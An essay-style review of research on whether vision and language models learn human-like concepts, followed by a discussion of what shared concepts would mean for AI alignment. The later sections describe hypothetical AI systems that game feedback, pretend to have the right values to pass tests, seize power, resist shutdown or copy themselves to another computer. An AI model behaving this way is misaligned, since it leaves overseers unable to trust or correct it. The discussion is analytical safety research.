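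A defender of the essay could exclude adversarial images and require only reliable recognition in ordinary and unusual photographs. Step 1 would then be much easier to satisfy, but it would no longer rule out hidden features, so the argument would depend mostly on step 3.

Networks lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures when they stop using hidden features. The most robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best ordinary networks get nearly 100%. This loss suggests that hidden features contain information about the category that the visible ones lack, contrary to step 3.

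There are other possible explanations. Adversarial training sets a harder task, so the network may have learned it less well. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust without hidden features, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one that uses them. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that an animal's ears may cover only a few pixels, so hidden features may help more than they would in a sharp photograph of a retriever.

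Which features predict best also depends on which pictures a system is given. If people often altered photographs to make it misclassify them, a faint pattern that used to indicate a dog would become unreliable, and even the limit predictor would give it less weight. Adversarial training uses such altered pictures, so step 3 is more plausible for systems trained that way. But people choose which changes the system should ignore, based on what they themselves can see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect networks to become both robust and interpretable only if their designers explicitly build human assumptions into the training.

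## Whether more capable models see more as people do

Adversarial training makes networks more human-like partly because people build their own assumptions into it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that greater capability alone will also make them more human-like. If more capable systems move towards the features that best predict category membership (step 2), and people use those same features (step 3), then systems that recognise objects better should also see more as people do, even if nobody aims for this.

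A network can be called more capable because it labels more pictures correctly, has more adjustable weights, or learned from more pictures. Networks also differ in their training objective, which is what they are trained to get right, such as a picture's label or caption. A change of objective is easy to mistake for a gain in capability, because new models usually differ from old ones in all these respects at once. CLIP, for example, learned from far more pictures than AlexNet and was trained to match pictures with captions instead of choosing labels, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

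### Predicting a monkey's neurons

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. To measure this similarity, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They predict each neuron's response from a weighted combination of the network's units, then test the predictions on pictures they didn't use to fit the weights.

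More accurate networks used to predict these neurons better. An early comparison found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and how well it predicted them, although the relationship was weaker among the best networks of the time. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that the relationship had since reversed.

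Researchers tested 135 networks on recordings of neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 pictures many times in different positions, so the researchers could map which parts of each picture made the neurons respond. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict these maps less well. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. The larger network's best-matching units responded strongly to the background. Extra training data, training without labels and training against adversarial images didn't improve the predictions.

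These recordings cover only 95 neurons, in areas the researchers had located by their response to faces. The neurons responded to other objects too, but the recordings are weak evidence of how monkeys see dogs, let alone how people do.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) draws on three benchmarks. The first is Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict recordings of neurons in monkeys. Predictions improved until networks labelled about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, then got worse as accuracy rose further. At their peak, they explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. The trend lines follow the best predictor at each level of accuracy, so a typical network does worse than they show.

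For the second benchmark, the researchers compared hundreds of networks from a public library with the earlier position-by-position recordings. The library finishes training every model on ImageNet in a standard way, which makes the models easier to compare. An earlier experiment measured how accurately five people labeled 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs. By that standard, 111 of the networks (30%) were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

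The networks' match with the neurons rose with accuracy up to a network called TResNet, then fell. Among networks less accurate than TResNet, the match was better for those that were more accurate or had learned from more data. None of the factors the researchers checked, including the number of weights, the training data and the type of design, explained the differences in match among the more accurate networks.

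### The parts of a picture that people point to

The third benchmark comes closest to the essay's claim, because it concerns the parts of a picture that people use to recognise objects. It relies on maps from ClickMe, a game in which players teach a neural network to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify them. Different players highlighted similar regions, and those regions helped people recognise objects much more than regions that merely catch the eye.

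To make a comparable map for a network, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's decision, and smoothed the result. They then correlated the two maps for each picture. On the photograph of the retriever, a network that depended on the muzzle and ears would probably match the players' map much better than one that depended on the lawn.

The match improved with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variation in people's maps. It then dropped steeply. Linsley and colleagues report that the more accurate networks relied more on background textures, watermarks and other things that people considered less important.

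This resembles the curve in Hubinger's post, though none of these benchmarks measures how easy a network is to interpret.

The result is consistent with step 2 but is a problem for step 3. If most of ImageNet's pictures of some object carry a watermark, the watermark helps to predict the label. A network that learns to use it is moving towards the features that predict best, but those aren't the features people use. A defender of the essay could answer that such a network has learned a shortcut, which step 1 excludes. That reply is fair for watermarks but less convincing for the decline as a whole, because the researchers found similar reversals for the monkeys' neurons when they measured accuracy on harder sets of pictures.

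The ClickMe benchmark may exaggerate the decline. A network's map shows only how it responds to tiny changes, and adversarial training directly alters that response, so it isn't surprising that an adversarially trained network came first. An ordinary network could rely on a dog's ears more than its map suggests. Players also highlight what they think will help the student, and may leave out background that they use themselves without noticing. Ahlert and colleagues compared measures of likeness and found that the match between maps of this kind did not correlate significantly with any other measure, so a fall on this one implies little about the rest.

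Training can reverse the decline. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced a method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network both for wrong labels and for differences between its map and the ClickMe map. For the 2023 study, the researchers trained six networks this way, using human maps for 200,000 pictures. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network, although their training included no recordings from monkeys.

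According to Linsley and colleagues, the harmonizer doesn't make networks less accurate. So two networks can label ImageNet images about equally well even though only one relies on the regions people point to. This is an example of the uniqueness problem in trained networks.

### Accuracy and the odd one out

More accurate vision models match people's judgements of similarity almost no better than less accurate ones. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested many vision models on the odd-one-out questions in the THINGS data. For each set of three pictures, they found the two that the model represented most similarly and counted the third as its answer.

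Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. The researchers also compared models that differed in one respect. Versions of ResNet-50 trained on different objectives varied considerably in how often they agreed with people. Networks of different designs trained on the same objective agreed with people about equally often, even though some were much more accurate than others. Making ImageNet models larger raised their accuracy but did not consistently make them more human-like.

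Models agreed with people more when they were trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled pictures. But among the models trained with captions, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less.

When the researchers sorted the questions by the concept that set one object apart, they could easily recover concepts related to animals and food from the networks' representations. Concepts related to sport or royalty were much harder to recover, especially from models trained on ImageNet. Dogs, the essay's main example, may therefore support its claim better than other examples would.

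Size does seem to help with another kind of task. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 networks' representations predicted people's choices as they learned from pictures. All but one did better than chance, and larger models tended to do better. The results agreed fairly well with two of four earlier tests based on similarity judgements, but correlated strongly and negatively with ClickMe scores. The networks that best predicted how people learn therefore tended to rely less on the parts of the picture that people use.

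Even ordinary models reproduce much of the human pattern of similarity. In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization* (2025), Carstensen, Favila and Frankland compared distances between pictures in 24 models with distances calculated from people's ratings of animals, furniture and other things. They sorted pairs of pictures into 100 groups by distance and averaged each group. Across these averages, the models' distances explained about 87% of the variation in people's, while a comparison of raw pixels explained only 8%.

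Averaging removes much of the noise, so the models would do worse at predicting people's judgments of any single pair. They also consistently placed very similar things too far apart. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, could be further apart in a model than people's ratings implied. This is a problem for the essay, because membership in a perceptual kind depends on seeing that two different-looking giraffes belong together.

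### Language models and other species

The results most favourable to the essay come from models that learn from language. Du and colleagues published one of them in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed odd-one-out judgements of the THINGS objects made by people and by two AI models: ChatGPT-3.5, which works only with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes in pictures.

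The researchers calculated the usual map of 66 numbers per object for people and for each model. Many of the numbers in both the human and model maps had an obvious meaning. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists human ones such as "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "wood-related or brown". Some of the models' numbers tracked whether a thing was an animal or had a fine-grained pattern. The models' maps aligned strongly with the human map and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

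This is good evidence that the models group things as people do, but the maps come from the models' answers, which can come from general knowledge. A model that has read that dogs and wolves are both canines can pick the table as the odd one out without using any visual feature of a dog. Two models are also too few to show a trend with capability.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, examined the internal states of a language model, LLaMA3-70B, instead. They showed it some worked examples, then gave it a description of an object and had it supply the word. They treated its internal state just before the answer as its representation of the object. With 48 or more examples, these states predicted 63.2% of people's choices in the THINGS data, where the practical maximum was 67.7%. Older word vectors, based on which words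 occur together, predicted 48.1%.

The model had never seen a picture, but it predicted choices that people made while looking at photographs. So a large part of how people judge these photographs must be recoverable from text. The part that isn't may matter most for perceptual kinds. Another version of the work, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), reports that the model diverged from people on some visually grounded dimensions.

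There is also some evidence of a trend among language models. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that in all four model families it tested, bigger and better models organised concepts in a more human-like way. It compared the models with knowledge bases such as WikiData, which are large collections of facts that people have written down, and not with anyone's perception.

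A language model can easily learn human categories because the text it learns from already uses them. Its success in doing so is encouraging if advanced AI systems will also learn from human text, but it does little to show that recognising things well is enough to produce human-like features.

People differ by age and culture, so a network may resemble some groups more than others. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared over 200 networks with macaques, US adults, children and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of lowland Bolivia. In each task, the viewer saw a picture and chose which of the other pictures went with it. One task depended on whether things looked alike or had similar meanings, a more abstract one on how regular a shape was, and the most abstract on relations between things.

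As the tasks got more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of human adults, and so did the monkeys'. Their patterns of similarity still had some structure that the networks shared with every human group. Recognising a dog is most like the least abstract of these tasks, where the networks behaved most like adults. This fits the essay's view that perceptual concepts are safer than theoretical ones. How well the networks matched people also depended on their design, size and training, and on whether they had learned from language. Size had not made a difference in the 2022 odd-one-out comparison.

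### Training on human judgements

If vision models don't become human-like by themselves, researchers can push them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a method that adjusts models to human judgements of similarity, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The obvious approach would be to retrain a model on the THINGS data. But as Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain, the dataset uses only a few thousand pictures, so a powerful model overfits to them and forgets many of its other skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

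1. They took a strong vision model, kept its weights fixed and trained a small add-on to predict people's odd-one-out choices. This was the teacher, and it matched people 61.7% of the time.
2. They used the teacher in place of people to produce millions of odd-one-out judgements about a million ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

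To test the students, the researchers collected new human choices for three kinds of question. A model's score in the table is how often it chose the answer that most people chose.

| The three pictures | Models before adjustment | Models after adjustment | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three things from one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
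| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4% to about 93% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model can score higher than people do because individuals sometimes depart from the majority answer, and a model that has learned the typical human answer does so less often.

Before adjustment, scores in the first and last rows differ widely. ViT-B, a standard classifier, scored 36.1% on broadly different categories, barely better than guessing. Yet every standard classifier scored at least 82% when two pictures came from one category and the third from another. So a classifier can separate categories much as people do but still poorly match human judgments of how those categories relate to each other. ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After the adjustment, it placed them close to other animals.

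The last row is the most relevant to the essay's claim, which is about category membership. There, ordinary classifiers were already about as human-like as they could be. The large disagreements are over questions such as whether a dog is more like a fish or a chair. A system could get those wrong and still classify every dog correctly, but the errors would matter to someone who wanted it to treat animals differently from objects.

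The adjusted models also became better at classifying images. The researchers gave each model one labelled example per category and tested it on ten datasets, and 32 of the 40 scores improved. On a dataset of pets, one model's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its previous level. The adjusted models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

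These gains give the essay some indirect support. If organising things as people do helps a system learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar pictures, then pressure to do both well could make a system more human-like. However, the vision models in the study hadn't come to organise things as people do on their own, and neither had much more general systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models but did substantially worse than the students.

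Those two are the newest frontier models in any of these comparisons. None of the studies tested a frontier model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the most recent gains in capability have changed the result.

There may also be a limit to how well any fixed representation can match people, because people's judgements depend on context. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people saw the three pictures alongside a deer, they picked the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. Letting context change how similar the model judged the pictures to be raised its accuracy by up to 15%, and the adjusted models from the *Nature* study improved too.

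### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner made networks more human-like without training them on similarity judgements. They gave the networks an easier task, keeping ImageNet's photographs but replacing its 1,000 labels with as few as two broad classes.

To make the new labels, the researchers ran every photograph through an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction in which its representations varied most. They then split the photographs into two equal halves along that direction. With CLIP, this first split separated natural things from manufactured ones, so most dogs would fall in one half and most tables in the other. A second split, along the direction of next-greatest variation, made four classes, and a third made eight. A label for one of eight classes carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten bits for one of 1,000.

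They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels. The design, photographs and training settings stayed the same, and only the number of classes changed. The network trained on eight classes from CLIP matched people's pattern of similarities on the THINGS data better than the 1,000-class network. It also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large model that learned without labels. The eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of the objects, and the match improved most, on average, for living things.

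Several controls help to narrow down the explanation:

- Labels based on raw pixels, such as overall brightness, gave a poor match with brain activity, worse than an untrained network. Having few classes is therefore not enough.
- Reducing the 1,000-class network's representation to its main directions didn't produce the same match, so coarse training does more than discard detail.
- ResNet-50 and two newer designs showed the same pattern, which rules out a quirk of one small network.
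- Eight classes made by hand also beat 1,000-class training on similarity. The researchers sorted ImageNet's categories by whether things were natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.
- Training on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the data, gave a closer match than training on 1,000 categories with all of it.

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its classes could have passed on human categories. This explanation is less likely because eight classes from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions, also beat 1,000-class training, although people still chose the photographs.

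A simpler explanation is that a network trained to tell a beagle from a basset hound must exaggerate small differences between dogs, which people mostly ignore when they compare a dog with a table. A network trained on broad labels can represent all dogs similarly. If this explanation is right, training on finer distinctions makes a network more expert and less like an ordinary person, as it does for dog breeders.

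The lead over the pretrained models is less certain than the lead over 1,000-class training, because Mehta and Bonner didn't test it for statistical significance and those models had learned from different data in different ways. The measure also rewards broad grouping, so a network can score well by separating animals from food and vehicles, even if it arranges the animals oddly relative to each other.

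More importantly, an eight-class network never learns to name a dog, so it doesn't satisfy the essay's first step, even though it may have the most human-like pattern of similarity in the study. The researchers accept that recognising many specific categories requires further learning, and suggest training on broad classes first. It is an open question whether the human-like pattern would remain after the network was trained on specific categories.

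Another change of objective helped. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) took four pretrained vision models and trained an additional network to pick up new tasks from a few examples. One task might be to spot small animals and another to spot things made of fabric. The network learned a fixed way of recombining each model's features. For all four models, the recombined features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original features did.

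A control network practised the same tasks but didn't have to work out each one from scratch, and in most comparisons it matched people less well. So having to learn quickly seems to have helped, beyond the effect of the tasks themselves. The result also depended on the choice of tasks, which the researchers derived from features inside CLIP. Tasks based on textures and parts of objects worked less well than those based on broad concepts.

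In these experiments, the training objective mattered more than size or accuracy. That weakens the essay's case, because step 2 relies on systems becoming more human-like as they get better at sorting things, regardless of their training. Its defenders can reply that accuracy on ImageNet is a narrow kind of capability. A system that can learn new tasks from a few examples and handle unfamiliar pictures is more broadly capable, and both abilities went along with more human-like representations. On this view, the networks that became less human-like were only getting better at one test. The argument would then depend on what developers train future systems to do, which the essay doesn't discuss.

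The direction of the trend also depends on which kind of likeness the researchers measured:

| Study | Kind of likeness | What varied | Change in likeness to people or monkeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | Responses of monkey neurons | Accuracy | Fell as accuracy rose |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Responses of monkey neurons | Accuracy | Rose, then fell |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Parts of the picture used | Accuracy | Rose, then fell steeply |
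| Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022 | Odd-one-out choices | Accuracy and size | Almost none |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022 | Odd-one-out choices | Objective and data | Large differences |
| *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* | Choices while learning | Size | Rose |
| *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* | Match with knowledge bases | Size and quality of language models | Rose |
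| *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* | Choices in matching tasks | Abstractness of the task | Fell as tasks got more abstract |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024 | Odd-one-out choices | Training on human-like judgements | Rose, most for broad categories |
| Mehta and Bonner | Pattern of similarities | Number of training classes | Higher with eight classes than with 1,000 |
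| Demircan and colleagues | Odd-one-out choices | Training to learn new tasks quickly | Rose |

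## What shared perceptual concepts would do for AI alignment

Suppose a future AI system tells dogs from other things by their ears, outline and coat. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, hope to use such shared concepts in two ways. They could find the part of the system that represents dogs and check whether its plans involve dogs. They could also give it a goal about dogs, such as keeping them safe, and expect the goal to refer to something already in its model of the world.

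*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. One example is a classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. A robot that guarded sheep with this classifier would chase them off the snow and might leave them on bare rock with a wolf. In another example, young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount of juice into both. An adult and a child could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who should get which glass.

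An AI system could share people's concepts without sharing their aims. It could recognise every dog that people recognise and be indifferent to all of them, but a goal about dogs would at least have something to refer to.

### Trees in a simulation and in a network

Wentworth considers both uses in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts by imagining a model that simulates the world, including a forest, molecule by molecule. The model could predict anything about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules belong to a tree. To give a system a goal about trees, you would also need a rule for picking them out, and that rule could be very hard to find. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough for either use.

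Real networks seem to be more convenient. In many of them, according to Wentworth, a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees. He thinks this happens because no real system can track every molecule, so it has to use short summaries, and "tree" is a good one. But some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars.

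Wentworth extends the argument to human values. He thinks "human" is a useful summary in the same way as "tree", and that a good model of people would include what they value, just as a good model of a tree includes how it branches. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict things would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

Researchers might then find the representation of human values by examining the network. Wentworth doubts this would be easy, because nobody knows what kind of thing to look for. You can search for a tree neuron by showing a network pictures with and without trees, but there is no comparable set of pictures with and without human values.

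Training might also make a system use the representation without anyone having to find it. If a system already has a good model of human values, it can score well on imperfect feedback about what people want by using that model. It could score even better by modelling how people give feedback, including their mistakes, but then it would be optimising for good feedback rather than for what people value. Wentworth hopes the feedback will be accurate enough to favour the first method but too noisy for the system to learn the second. He warns that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist.

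Mislabelled photographs in ImageNet are a small example of this problem. A classifier can learn what a dog is or what the labellers tend to call a dog, and Northcutt and his co-authors found signs that the larger of two networks had learned more of the labellers' errors. If that is typical, a narrower range of feedback will be suitable as systems become more capable.

Wentworth gave the training step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the simple representation exists. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. These are personal guesses. He was fairly confident that systems would have the concept but much less confident that training would make it their goal.

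A more modest plan relies on a system's representations of things people care about, such as dogs, trees and other people, instead of a concept of human values. A system that represents those things could be given goals about them. This plan depends more directly on the essay's claim about perceptual kinds, but someone still has to choose the goals.

### Faces without noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one can ruin the result. A system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment.

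Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction), answers with an analogy to faces, which are fragile in the same sense because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace shows eight portraits from a website of generated faces, which she says she didn't cherry-pick, and recalls only one serious failure from the site, a face made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but Grace thinks a network that learns from many examples is more likely to get things slightly wrong than to leave out a whole component.

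Grace also doesn't think that a system needs to learn human values perfectly. People's values probably differ somewhat even after long reflection. If a system's values differed from yours by no more than another person's do, leaving the future to the system should be no worse than leaving it to that person. She says the difference could be larger if the system has too few examples to learn from, or if it understands that it is in training and pretends to have the right values.

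Critics replied that she was comparing two different tasks. A face generator produces typical faces, while a system with a goal searches for whatever best meets that goal. The picture a network scores as most face-like may not look like a face.

### A typical dog and the most dog-like picture

The same difference arises with pictures of dogs. Write P(x | dog) for how probable a picture x is among pictures of dogs, and s(x) for the score a classifier gives that picture as a dog. A system can then produce a picture in two ways:

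- **Sampling:** draw x at random, with probability P(x | dog).
- **Searching:** choose the x that makes s(x) as large as possible.

Sampling pictures of dogs from a model might produce a retriever on a lawn, then a spaniel on a sofa. If one picture in a thousand is green goo, you see goo about once in a thousand tries. But a thorough search for the highest-scoring picture will return a meaningless pattern if even one scores higher than every real dog, however rare such patterns are.

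Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has 256 possible values, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible pictures to search. A classifier wrong about one in a trillion of them would still be wrong about 10⁷³⁸⁶. Real classifiers do much worse. When Salvatore and colleagues adjusted random noise until networks assigned it to a particular category with high confidence, most of the results still looked like noise.

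Defenders of Grace's analogy point out that "most dog-like" could also mean the most probable picture of a dog. Some face generators turn a list of random numbers into a portrait, and setting every number to its most likely value produces an ordinary face. But the most probable example is often not what people want. Someone who asks for an excellent essay, or a cure for a disease, wants something atypical. A language model's most probable essay may be only one word long, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole.

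A compromise is to search for a high score while penalising improbable pictures, for example by maximising

s(x) + λ log P(x | dog)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the result close to ordinary dogs, while a small one lets the search drift towards noise. The penalty makes the search safer, but it also makes it harder for a system to find anything unlike what it has already seen.

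To read a system's internal states, researchers mostly need its concepts to match human ones on inputs that actually occur. If a neuron responds to dogs in ordinary pictures, researchers can use it to tell when a dog is present, even if some pattern of noise would also activate it. The neuron becomes less reliable if developers train the system to avoid setting off an alarm connected to it, because the training would favour any internal state that doesn't trigger the alarm, including one that represents dogs differently.

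The risk of relying on a learned concept depends on the goal. Keeping a particular dog off the road takes little more than recognising it. Producing as many dogs as possible is riskier, even though the dogs don't have to be extreme in any way. The system would do best by making whatever its classifier counts as a dog with the fewest resources, and a printed pattern takes fewer resources than a puppy. Grace's analogy is therefore good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts, but weak evidence that those concepts would stay reliable under this kind of search.

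### Reliable without being human-like

A system might be safe even if its concepts don't quite match people's. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith defends this view against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

As he reconstructs the book's argument, current training methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange motives that happened to lead to highly rated behaviour. The world such a system would like best would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, could take over and create it.

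Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives will be alien. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as possible over the long run would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for something less demanding, namely systems that follow instructions and reject chances to seize power or resist being shut down. He compares two tasks:

1. Find the pictures that contain cats, and choose one.
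2. Find the actions that fit a common-sense reading of the instructions, and choose one.

Image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial images, so they apparently do the first task in a partly alien way. Carlsmith thinks they can still be reliable enough on new kinds of pictures, and that the same may be true of the second task.

Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Two honest people may likewise disagree about strange cases while agreeing about nearly all everyday ones. A schmonest system could therefore be honest whenever it mattered, although people would find it harder to predict. He also thinks honesty usually works as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, without looking for the most honest statement. Even a system that did look for the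 most schmonest action would have no obvious reason to take over the world.

The comparison with classifiers somewhat overstates how well they handle new kinds of picture. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the evidence, but his sense is that doing well on such pictures is "not that hard". Wildlife classifiers still struggle in new regions, and the vision-only networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested did much worse when objects were rotated. Gemini's near-human score on the same pictures fits his claim much better. Carlsmith also says a system able to destroy the world would have to meet a radically higher standard than an image classifier.

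The best answer to him is that a filter can come under pressure too. Suppose a delivery robot can take any of 1,000 routes. It rejects those where it detects a dog, then takes the fastest one left. The 100 fastest routes all cross a park and have a dog on the path, and the detector independently misses 1% of dogs. If the robot considered one route at random, there would be only a 0.1% chance that the route had a dog on it and passed the filter. But because it takes the fastest route that passes, the chance that it ends up on a route with a dog is

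1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A detector that missed one dog in 10,000 would cut this chance to about 1%. With 10,000 such routes, the chance would be back to 63%. A filter that is reliable enough for a system with a few options can fail when a more capable system finds many more.

Carlsmith recognises this problem, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If you block some of the ways a system could gain power to pursue its goal, it may find a similar way that you didn't block. He points out that the problem would also affect systems with entirely human ideals of honesty and virtue, so human-like concepts wouldn't remove it. Part of his solution is to limit the dangerous options a system has, which should be easier for systems of intermediate ability.

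Yudkowsky and Soares expect such limits to fail for superintelligent AI. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they write that such an AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could make a system more capable only while dangerous options are out of reach, test it thoroughly at its new level, and keep training it on the tasks it performs. That might work if developers are patient and the tests are informative. The tests would mislead them if the system behaved well only to pass. Carlsmith takes this danger very seriously, and it doesn't arise with image classifiers. He also says that relying on alien motives in systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous.

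If he is right about systems of intermediate ability, the essay's conclusion about dogs matters less, because a roughly human concept would be enough. A close match would be most valuable in systems that search through very many options, since they are most likely to find the cases where their concepts differ from human ones.

### From dogs to goodness

An act of kindness and an act of manipulation can look identical on film, so goodness lacks the kind of visible features, such as ears and a muzzle, that make it easy to agree about dogs.

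| What helps learners agree | Dogs | Goodness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable appearance | Similar bodies, despite differences between breeds | None |
| Many examples | Huge numbers of photographs | Huge amounts of writing, but little about situations nobody has faced |
| Agreed verdicts | Nearly always, except for cases such as hybrids | Often in everyday life, but not on many important questions |
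| An independent check | Ancestry and DNA | None that everyone accepts |

The main reason for hope is that AI systems learn from so much writing. Carlsmith therefore expects them to acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, when those concepts can still shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Xu and colleagues' language model predicted people's judgements of photographs without having seen any, so a model might also learn to predict moral judgements without any moral experiences.

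Wentworth argues that a system could summarise human values even if they are an evolutionary jumble, because trees are an evolutionary jumble too and "tree" is still a useful summary.

A system can learn what people mean by "good" without trying to be good. It is also unclear whose meaning the system should learn. Rane and colleagues point out that two people's ideas of an apple are similar enough for them to talk about apples without trouble, while their ideas of love or democracy may not be. Grace finds differences between people reassuring, because they suggest a system doesn't have to match one exact set of values. But a range wide enough to include everyone's values would include some that most people find appalling.

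A deeper doubt is whether human values are the right target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. They argue that, on a wide range of approaches to alignment and ethics, solving the alignment problem requires addressing evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. Natural selection is less of a worry for perceptual concepts. An animal with mistaken values could still have many offspring, but one that couldn't tell a wolf from a bush would not live long. As Quine noted, natural selection therefore gives some reason to trust people's sense of similarity.

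The essay's historical argument also leads to a different conclusion for moral concepts. People today have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks, but they reject the slavery that many Greeks considered just. If that change is progress, a very capable system might revise our moral concepts further, much as the essay expects it to revise our concepts in physics. People might then be unable to tell whether the system had improved on their idea of goodness or lost it.

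Many safety instructions don't require a concept of goodness. To stop when someone presses a switch, a system needs concepts of a person, a switch and stopping, which are much closer to "dog" than to "justice". The difficulty lies in cases the instruction doesn't cover, such as when a system copies itself to another computer and then stops as asked.
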